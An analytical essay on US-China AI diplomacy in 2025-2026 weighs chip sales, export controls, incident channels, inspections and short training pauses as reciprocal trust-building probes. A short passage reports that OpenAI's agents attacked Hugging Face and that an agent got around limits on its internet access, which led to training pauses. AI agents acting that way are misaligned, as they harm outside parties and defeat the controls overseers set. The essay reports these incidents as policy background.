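In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. Trump said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, which made the sale sound a little like a conciliatory gesture. The rest read more like a business deal, with the American government taking 25 percent of the proceeds and Trump stressing the benefits to American jobs and taxpayers. He did not ask China to limit anything in return.

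Beijing responded coolly. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese officials told companies to buy the chips only when necessary. By November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's attempt to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

China's refusal is weak evidence that it was rejecting an offer of peace, because either a benign or a hostile Chinese government might refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off at any time. Bulk purchases would have been just as hard to interpret, since both types of government would like more computing power. The sale was also a poor test from the American side, because Washington can cancel a license whenever it likes but can't get back the chips that China has already received.

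According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump later suggested that Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. It also reports that on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting such data centers and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The new rules could therefore matter much more to China than the H200 licenses.

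China's Commerce Ministry said that the rules broke understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. But on November 24 it took a more restrained step, extending the suspension of its curbs on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. China had suspended the curbs under the trade truce, and the suspension was about to run out. As The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out, letting it lapse would have allowed Beijing to retaliate without announcing anything new.

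This is one of the few recorded occasions when either government passed up an easy chance to hurt the other. It is mild evidence that Beijing values the truce, although its reasons may have little to do with good intentions toward the United States. Xi faces a major party congress in 2027 and wants a quiet year. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what to do and that it still had "many options", which is also consistent with waiting for a better moment to retaliate.

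### The companies that paused

The clearest acts of restraint in 2026 came from companies. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

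The companies lost time by pausing, which is more than either government gave up by agreeing to a dialogue. But a company that can't control its agents has a selfish reason to pause, whatever it thinks of China. None of the companies invited Beijing to reciprocate, and no Chinese company or official is known to have responded with a similar pause. Because nobody asked for a response, the lack of one is little evidence of China's intentions.

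On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors, and within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match it. This response to a rival's public, one-sided commitment is closer to Osgood's method than most of what the two governments have done. But both companies were American and under pressure from recent accidents, and Altman had so far only made a promise.

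Chinese officials could not reasonably take any of this as a sign of what the American government wanted, because some American companies were slowing down while the president promised that the country would not. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that the country was not going to put on the brakes. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

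This division also makes it harder to use a pause to test China. If a company pauses for its own reasons and its government disowns the idea, China does not know who is making the offer or who would reward a response.

### What Beijing offers instead

China's own proposals mostly concern international institutions. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. After the September summit, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that China wanted a fair global system of AI governance centered on the United Nations and was also ready to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he presented the bilateral dialogue as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries.

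American officials distrust these proposals much as Chinese officials distrust American ones. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. An international body could constrain the leading country in AI more than others, so the United States has a reason to refuse whatever its intentions, just as China has a reason to refuse a freeze. China also gives up little by proposing an institution that would mainly restrain another country.

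American distrust also has a history. The Los Angeles Times notes that Washington came to regret the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and of the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations with Beijing.

Beijing has similar grounds for doubting American offers. On November 15, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. Both a benign American government that feared theft and one that hoped to keep China permanently behind would want such a declaration.

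Testing may be the most promising area of overlap. Bessent hopes to exchange methods for evaluating models before their release, and Gilad Abiri suggests in his Caixin commentary that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri was not writing for the Chinese government, so his agreement with Bessent does not establish China's official position.

### How close the record comes to Osgood's rules

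No government has tried GRIT on AI. Each of Osgood's main rules has some counterpart in the record, but the counterparts come from different years, different subjects and sometimes different countries:

| Osgood's rule | The nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Announce a policy of reducing tension | The leaders' agreement to plan for "strategic stability", while both countries kept competing over chips |
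| Take a small, noticeable step alone | The American commitment on nuclear decisions in 2022, which few people noticed |
| Invite a response without dictating it | Washington's appeal to China in 2024, which did specify the response |
| Carry out each step on schedule | The incident channel, which was not working two months after the agreement |
| Continue without an answer | The American nuclear commitment, which stood for two years before China made a similar one |
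| Meet a hostile act with a measured response | China's warning about the chip rules, followed by its extension of the mineral suspension |
| Enlarge the steps that the rival answers | The move from nuclear decisions in 2024 to military decisions in 2026, so far only in Bessent's spoken account |

The last row comes closest to a graduated process. If the two governments wrote down and defined a rule for military decisions, they would replace a promise that restrains neither of them with one that might restrain both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve such talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

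Events since 2023 give an American official little reason to change his estimate of China's intentions. The nuclear statement, the dialogue and the channel count for less than three separate pieces of evidence, because the wish to avoid an accident explains all of them. China is also behind, which gives it reasons to be agreeable that may not last. Its conduct has shown that Beijing cares a great deal about chips, dislikes American proposals for limits, and will sign statements that require it to give up nothing. It has not shown whether Beijing would honor a larger agreement or exploit it.

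A Chinese official would have at least as much trouble judging American intentions. Over the same period, the United States proposed a safety channel, sold China its second-best chips, cut off China's access to better ones abroad, organized American partners to protect their technology and declared that it would not slow down. Bessent sees no contradiction in these steps, saying that the United States wants to reduce its risks without breaking off economic ties and that a technological lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. This policy is coherent for a country that only wants to be safe, but a country that wanted to dominate would have little reason to act differently.

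## Which AI moves could serve as probes

Beijing has so far answered American approaches on AI with statements that cost it almost nothing, so Washington has learned little from the answers. An initiator that wants to learn more has to choose its step with the answer in mind. Five tests help to sort the candidates:

1. The rival can observe the step, and the initiator can observe the answer.
2. A hostile rival would find the step costly to match, and costlier than a benign one would.
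3. The initiator can undo the step's effects before the rival can exploit them.
4. The step gives up no decisive ground, meaning an advantage that the initiator could not regain before the rival used its absence.
5. The rival can answer in kind.

The fifth test requires the same kind of step in return, whereas Osgood would have accepted any friendly response. If the United States opened a data center to inspectors and China responded by buying more soybeans, nobody could tell whether China had given up as much. Requiring the same kind of step makes the comparison possible, but it also shows a rival that is only pretending to cooperate exactly what to copy.

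The second and fourth tests often conflict. Two governments competing for the same prize tend to lose the same things by taking the same step, so a step that would hurt a hostile rival will probably hurt the initiator too. The useful exceptions are steps that give up something a government needs only if it means to attack or cheat. Gorbachev took such a step when he withdrew Soviet tank divisions from Eastern Europe, but there are few equally clear examples in AI.

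### Why restraint in AI is hard to observe

Kennedy could promise to stop atmospheric tests without asking for inspectors because wind carries radioactive dust from such tests across borders. In 1949, American aircraft collected dust from the first Soviet atomic explosion within days, before Moscow had said anything about it. A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, leaves no such trace in the air, and from outside, a data center used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

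*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other forces, which is partly why governments let them in. Inspectors assessing an AI model's capabilities would probably need its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it, which would expose military and commercial secrets.

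AI equipment is easier to find than software because large data centers need land, power lines and thousands of specialized chips. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect that the two countries would verify any commitments by tracking the use of computing power. That may be enough to verify a modest claim, such as that one data center is not training a model this month, since inspectors can check it at a single site. Showing that nobody in China is training such a model is much harder. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centers might require a government to accept fairly invasive tracking of computing power across its territory. An initiator should therefore prefer steps for which it can check the rival's response at a single site.

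Governments can also make restraint easier to see. Vaynman and Volpe point out that long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites until the superpowers buried their missiles in hardened silos and left the space rockets above ground. They suggest that military AI could likewise run on separate networks and distinct hardware. If both countries did this, opening a civilian data center would expose fewer military secrets, but the military sites that a suspicious rival most wants to see would stay closed.

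Companies conduct most of the important training runs, so a government may not know enough to report its own country's restraint. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, says that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has broad power over its technology companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.

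A rival may not believe this ignorance is real. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google-owned DeepMind. These military writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Officials who think this way could read one company's pause as a message from Washington and another's refusal to pause as a sign that Washington did not mean it.

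### An early catalogue of signals

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to list the costly signals available in AI. It sorts them by the four kinds of cost that Patell and Guest later used. The first two columns below follow CSET, and the third is a judgment about how its examples have fared.

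| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | Prospects as probes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | Poor. A new president reversed the main American policy at no obvious price |
| Sunk cost | Licensing and registration rules, large investments in testing facilities | Weak. Either type might pay, and Washington has paid little |
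| Installment cost | Continuing verification, tools to account for chips in data centers | The most promising, though the technology is immature |
| Reducible cost | More interpretable models, work on standards | Weak. Both types gain from them, and outsiders can hardly judge the sacrifice |

The policy in the first row was President Biden's executive order on safe AI, which he signed the month the report appeared. Owen Daniels of CSET discussed it that December in *Costly signaling* (2023), an article on clear signals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, note that agencies had already completed most of the tasks it set, but all their work under it became subject to review. A penalty for backing down deters only leaders who would suffer it, and Trump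 had campaigned on dropping the order.

For the second row, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal body for testing AI at $15 million. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

CSET's definition of a costly signal is also too broad for choosing a probe from the catalogue. The report calls a signal costly if the sender would lose something by breaking its word. A probe must also burden a hostile government more than a benign one, but licensing rules burden both.

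Two of CSET's warnings still apply. A signal can offend people it was not meant for, as when American statements about "democratic AI" unsettle partners who do not share democratic values. And CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* observes that signals can be powerful when governments and companies send them together, but in 2026 American companies and the US president sent opposite signals.

### Reporting one's own accidents

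The useful step that requires the least sacrifice is to tell the rival about a serious AI accident at home before the rival hears of it elsewhere. The September agreement on an incident channel provides a way to do so. A report would cause the initiator some embarrassment and may draw attacks from its domestic opponents, but it would not reduce any lead it has in AI. The report should leave out technical details that would help someone repeat the accident on purpose.

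The most informative response would be a prompt report of an equally embarrassing accident, preferably at a state laboratory or a company the government favors. A hostile government has more reason to hide such an accident, because reporting it might reveal a secret program. A report of an incident that newspapers have already covered provides almost no evidence of the rival's intentions. The initiator can also compare the rival's report with what its own intelligence agencies know. If they have learned of three accidents and the rival reports only the mildest, the omission is also evidence about its intentions.

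The initiator can withdraw this step by no longer reporting accidents. The step is only partly reversible because the rival keeps what it has learned, but a description of a past accident is rarely worth much.

Silence is easy to misread because it may mean that the rival is hiding something, that nothing happened, or that its government never found out. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious incident in a given period and a 60 percent chance that the rival's government hears of it. Suppose also that a benign government reports 70 percent of the incidents it hears of, and a hostile one 20 percent. An official who starts out thinking there is a 33 percent chance that the rival is benign should raise that estimate to 64 percent after a report, but lower it only to 30 percent after silence.

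Better domestic reporting of AI incidents would help both governments. Some American states have passed reporting laws, but Lee and Hedlin say federal bills have stalled in Congress. They add that the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. Until that changes, a Chinese official should not treat American silence about an incident as concealment.

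Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity. A rival is more likely to answer a move that addresses a shared weakness, but its answer reveals less about its intentions, because a hostile government wants its banks to keep working as much as a benign one does.

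### Exchanging tests

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects an exchange of evaluation methods. The initiator would risk little if it chose its tests carefully. A test of whether a model obeys a shutdown order reveals little, but a test of whether it can design a pathogen may include knowledge that everyone wants to keep from spreading. Developers can also use any test as a training target.

A rival's willingness to share unflattering results reveals more about its intentions than its willingness to swap methods, since even a hostile rival would gladly swap methods to learn from them. The initiator could hand over a test, run it on one of its own leading models, disclose a failure and ask the rival to do the same.

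The initiator can check some of the answers. Chinese companies publish the weights (numerical parameters) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation, which found that the safeguards on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. If Beijing reported a much better result for the same model, Washington would know something was wrong. This check does not work for models that a company or an army keeps to itself.

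Either side can end the exchange at any time, though neither can take back a method the other has learned. The main danger is reading too much into success, because scientists who get on well and solve a technical problem together show very little about what their governments would do with a decisive lead.

### Notice of large training runs

An initiator could announce its largest training runs weeks in advance, giving the developer, the starting date and the rough amount of computing power, but not the model's design. Armed forces already give notice of large exercises and missile launches so that other countries do not mistake them for attacks.

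Such notices help the rival judge how fast the initiator is moving, which may prompt the rival to hurry. If they name the site, they also help spies and saboteurs. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, points out in his chapter of the 2025 collection that openness about technology can reduce a rival's suspicion and increase its ability to attack. Naming only the region would reduce this risk but make the notice harder to check.

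A reassuring response would be notices of training runs that match what the initiator's intelligence agencies later see in chip deliveries, power use and finished models. Notice of a run the agencies had missed would be more reassuring still. A rival that was only mimicking cooperation would probably announce its commercial runs and leave out the military ones, so even complete and accurate notices from well-known companies should not raise trust much.

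Notice of large training runs is among the easiest steps to withdraw, because the initiator can stop giving it and old notices soon lose their value. But the threshold for a "large" run will need frequent revision. Brundage and Werner recall that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model outperformed some American models with a fraction of their training compute. A rival could stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, without intending to deceive, or by splitting one run into several.

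Washington would also have to rebuild its own sources of information about training runs. Biden's executive order required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models in training, and that requirement ended with the order. Without a replacement, an American notice would list only the runs that companies chose to mention, and a Chinese official who later discovered an unlisted run might reasonably call the notice false.

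### Opening a data center

The initiator can start by declaring a single civilian data center and letting foreign or neutral inspectors count its chips, measure its power use and confirm that nobody is training a model of a certain kind there. The inspectors would not see the models themselves. Brundage and Werner suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as inspiration. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an underground nuclear explosion at its own test site, so that both could learn how well the instruments worked before relying on them.

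Inspection visits have greater drawbacks than a notice. Inspectors may learn how the owner arranges its machines, which is a trade secret, and where the building is vulnerable. They would keep that knowledge even if the United States ended the visits. The owner, usually a company, may also refuse to let them in.

How much a reciprocal inspection reveals depends largely on who chooses the sites that the rival opens. Suppose a hostile government is doing forbidden work at 2 of its 20 large data centers. If it picks the sites, the inspectors will find nothing. If the initiator picks five at random, they have a 45 percent chance of visiting at least one of the two. Any government would dislike the intrusion, but one with a secret program would also risk exposure. The rival's consent to let the initiator choose is therefore better evidence of its intentions than anything the inspectors are likely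 to find.

Even this evidence is limited, because the forbidden work may be at a site outside the twenty on the list. A benign government may also refuse because its data centers hold unrelated military or commercial secrets. The initiator could weaken that reason for refusing by letting the rival exclude a few sites, but a hostile rival would exclude the ones where the forbidden work is done.

### A pause with an end date

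For a fixed period, the initiator could have its developers stop one kind of training, such as training models by trial and error to break into computer systems. A narrow pause sets developers back less than a general one. It also lets the engineers continue related work, just as weapons scientists could keep testing underground after 1963.

To estimate the cost, we need to know how large the lead is. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute measured part of it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The closed models that it used for comparison were American. If the United States paused for two months and China did not, the pause would use up

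2/7 ≈ 29 percent to 2/4 = 50 percent

of such a lead. A second unanswered pause of the same length would bring the total to between 57 and 100 percent. Most of the gaps that AISI measured in 2025 were six to ten months, and two months would have used up only 20 to 33 percent of those. A pause of fixed length becomes more expensive as the rival catches up.

These figures could be too high or too low. The gap was measured only on cyber tasks, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities, and China may have better unreleased models. On the other hand, the comparison predates any Chinese equivalent of the large jump in American cyber ability in April 2026, and the later joint evaluation found that Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models.

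The calculation also assumes that the pause stops all American progress on these tasks while China continues at full speed. If only a quarter of the progress came from the paused training, a two-month pause would shorten the lead by half a month, or 7 to 13 percent. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, as the White House alleges, a pause would slow them too. If China also paused, the lead in months would stay about the same.

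A matching pause would be a sacrifice for a hostile rival that hoped to overtake the United States in this field, unless the rival had no such training planned. The Soviet Union similarly gave up little by stopping its nuclear tests in March 1958. The initiator would learn more by proposing the pause when it believed its rival was about to begin a large training run. It would also need inspectors at the relevant sites, since a rival could otherwise announce a pause and keep working.

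The pause ends automatically on the announced date, so officials do not need to agree to withdraw it, but the lost months cannot be recovered.

### Laws at home

A government can also reveal something about itself by how it governs at home. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev released dissidents and allowed more open debate, which led many Western officials to trust him more before he had made his large troop cuts. According to recent research on trust between states, such choices can matter because a domestic reform may be worth making whatever the rival does. A benign government can therefore adopt it without fear of being cheated, and a government that declines cannot give that fear as its reason.

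A small change to Kydd's game shows the advantage. Suppose a safety law makes a benign government better off by α/3, however its rival behaves, and leaves a hostile government worse off by α/3. The benign government will pass the law no matter how little it trusts its rival, so the upper limit on α disappears. The lower limit stays at 2*t*, because a hostile government can still gain 2*t*/3 later by appearing benign. If the later prize is worth 20 times as much as the law, a hostile government will also pass the law whenever it sees more than a 2.5 percent chance that its rival is benign.

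The other condition is that the domestic choice has some connection with the government's aims abroad, and in AI that connection looks weak. Lee and Hedlin report that China's internet regulator recently required controls on model behavior, safety testing and protection against loss of control. A government might want such rules because it fears accidents or wants obedient companies, and it could have either motive while planning to dominate its neighbors. A law that also bound the army and the state's own laboratories would be much better evidence, because a hostile government would want to leave those unrestricted.

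Some rules are harder still to interpret. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same commentary, adds that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such a limit, American officials could see it as restraint or as a decision to keep the best models for the state.

A law that requires companies to report accidents burdens the initiator little and is useful whatever the rival does. A law that slows development lacks this advantage, because how much it harms the initiator depends on whether the rival slows down too. How easily the initiator can withdraw a rule depends on its form. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did, so a rival has little reason to rely on one. A statute takes longer to repeal, which makes it more believable but leaves the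 initiator bound for longer if the rival exploits it.

### Steps that make poor probes

A spoken pledge, such as the one about human control that Bessent described in November, passes most of the tests because it changes so little. It requires no concession and either side can drop it, so a hostile government would make it as readily as a benign one.

Selling advanced chips, such as the H200, has the opposite fault, because the seller cannot take back what it has delivered. China also has no equivalent chips to offer in return.

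Publishing the weights of a leading model is a worse probe. AISI notes that after release anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, so the developer can never withdraw it. The rival could use the model immediately, and could reciprocate without changing its policy, since Chinese companies already publish their weights for their own reasons.

An open-ended general halt has serious advocates. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by VOA, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. Advocates want a halt because the technology is dangerous, and they may be right whatever China intends. But a halt risks a lot as a way to learn about China, because if China continued, a lead of seven months could be gone in seven months. Without an end date, the initiator also has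 no obvious point at which to conclude that its rival won't reciprocate.

Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to fix security flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the world's computing depends on. This would benefit everyone, including China. The proposal falls between the good and the poor candidates for a probe. An intelligence agency that reports a flaw instead of saving it for an attack gives up a weapon, which a hostile government would be reluctant to do. But outsiders can't see how many flaws the agency has kept.

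The ratings below are judgments, and they apply to the careful versions of the steps described above. "Strong" always means that the step does well on that test.

| Step | Observable | Costly for a hostile type to match | Reversible | Gives up no decisive ground | Answerable in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident | Strong | Fair, if the incident was secret | Fair | Strong | Strong |
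| Sharing evaluation methods | Strong | Weak, unless results follow | Fair | Strong | Strong |
| Notice of large training runs | Fair | Weak to fair | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Monitoring one data center | Strong at that site | Fair, or strong if the initiator picks the site | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Two-month pause on one class | Weak without monitoring | Fair to strong | Weak | Fair once, weak if repeated | Strong |
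| Binding domestic regulation | Strong for the text, fair for enforcement | Weak, unless it binds the state | Fair | Strong for reporting rules | Fair |
| Spoken pledge | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Chip sales | Strong | Weak | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Release of model weights | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Open-ended general halt | Weak | Strong, if real | Weak | Weak | Fair |

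No single step does well on every test, but reporting a serious incident comes closest. Monitoring does less well overall, but it would make a notice or a pause more valuable by letting somebody check it.

### A ladder with three rungs

A government could therefore begin with incident reports, move on to notices, and try a monitored pause only after the rival had answered both. Suppose the United States goes first and sets its loss limit at four weeks of lead, or roughly 13 to 23 percent of a lead of four to seven months. An unanswered two-month pause would exceed that limit by itself. The pause in this sequence lasts three weeks, which leaves one week to cover any speedup China gets from the notices.

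| Rung | Likely response of a benign type | Likely response of a mimic | When to stop | Largest planned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report a serious incident that is not yet public | A comparable report, perhaps late or incomplete | A minor incident, or one that is about to become public | After three unanswered reports, or one deliberate falsehood | No lead, some embarrassment |
| 2. Give notice of large training runs for six months | Notices that mostly match other evidence, with some mistakes | Full notice of commercial runs, none of military ones | If China leaves a large undeclared run unexplained for 30 days | One week |
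| 3. Pause one class of training for three weeks, with inspectors | A matching pause at sites that Washington chooses, after much argument about secrets | A pause at sites that Beijing chooses, or when it has no such training planned | On the announced date, or at the first confirmed breach | Three weeks |

The first rung allows three attempts because a benign government may not reciprocate at first, either because it is suspicious or because it has no accident to report. The third allows only one because each attempt requires a larger concession. The two sides would also have to agree before rung 3 on what the inspectors may see, so it is closer to a negotiated arrangement than to a pure initiative. Washington could still announce a pause first and admit inspectors to its own sites without waiting for a promise.

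This example uses invented figures to show where the information would come from. An official starts with *t* at one-third and counts any genuine incident report as an answer to the first rung. The percentages for hostile rivals at the second and third rungs include only those that answered the earlier rungs.

| Rung | Benign rivals that answer | Hostile rivals that answer | Trust after an answer |
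|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 38% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 72% |

The rival's first two answers together raise trust by 13 percentage points, and the third raises it by 26. Only the third lifts trust above two-thirds, the level an earlier example required for a risky next step. If the rival refused at the third rung, trust would fall to 30 percent, slightly below where it began. The result depends heavily on the guess that just 20 percent of the remaining hostile rivals would accept a monitored pause. If half of them would, trust would be only 51 percent even after the rival had answered every move.

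On these figures, a benign rival would reciprocate at all three rungs only about a third of the time. A government that treated anything less as proof of hostility would misjudge most benign rivals.

### Would a mimic answer the safe rungs?

Critics of any such ladder can point out that the rungs safe enough to try are the ones a hostile government would answer in order to appear benign. A government that hopes for a decisive lead in AI loses almost nothing by admitting to an accident or announcing a commercial training run. It would also lose little by pausing one kind of training for three weeks if that persuaded the United States to take a larger risk later. The formal models support this criticism, and the low ratios of benign to hostile answers on the ladder's first two rungs already reflect part of it.

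The best reply is that a carefully designed step can hurt a hostile rival without endangering the initiator. Washington gives up nothing by choosing which Chinese data centers to inspect. China loses some privacy, and if it has a secret program, it may lose that too. Reports from the rival work in a similar way if the initiator can check them against its own intelligence. The lower rungs also let both sides practice using the channel, sending notices and working with inspectors before anything important depends on them, as the Joint Verification Experiment did for nuclear tests.

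This reply works against a rival that is already cheating, because there is something for inspectors to find. It is much weaker against a rival that has no secret program today but intends to start one when it is stronger. That government could honestly open every listed site, answer every report and pass every inspection. The loss limit caps what it could take during the climb, but nothing on these three rungs would distinguish it from a benign government.
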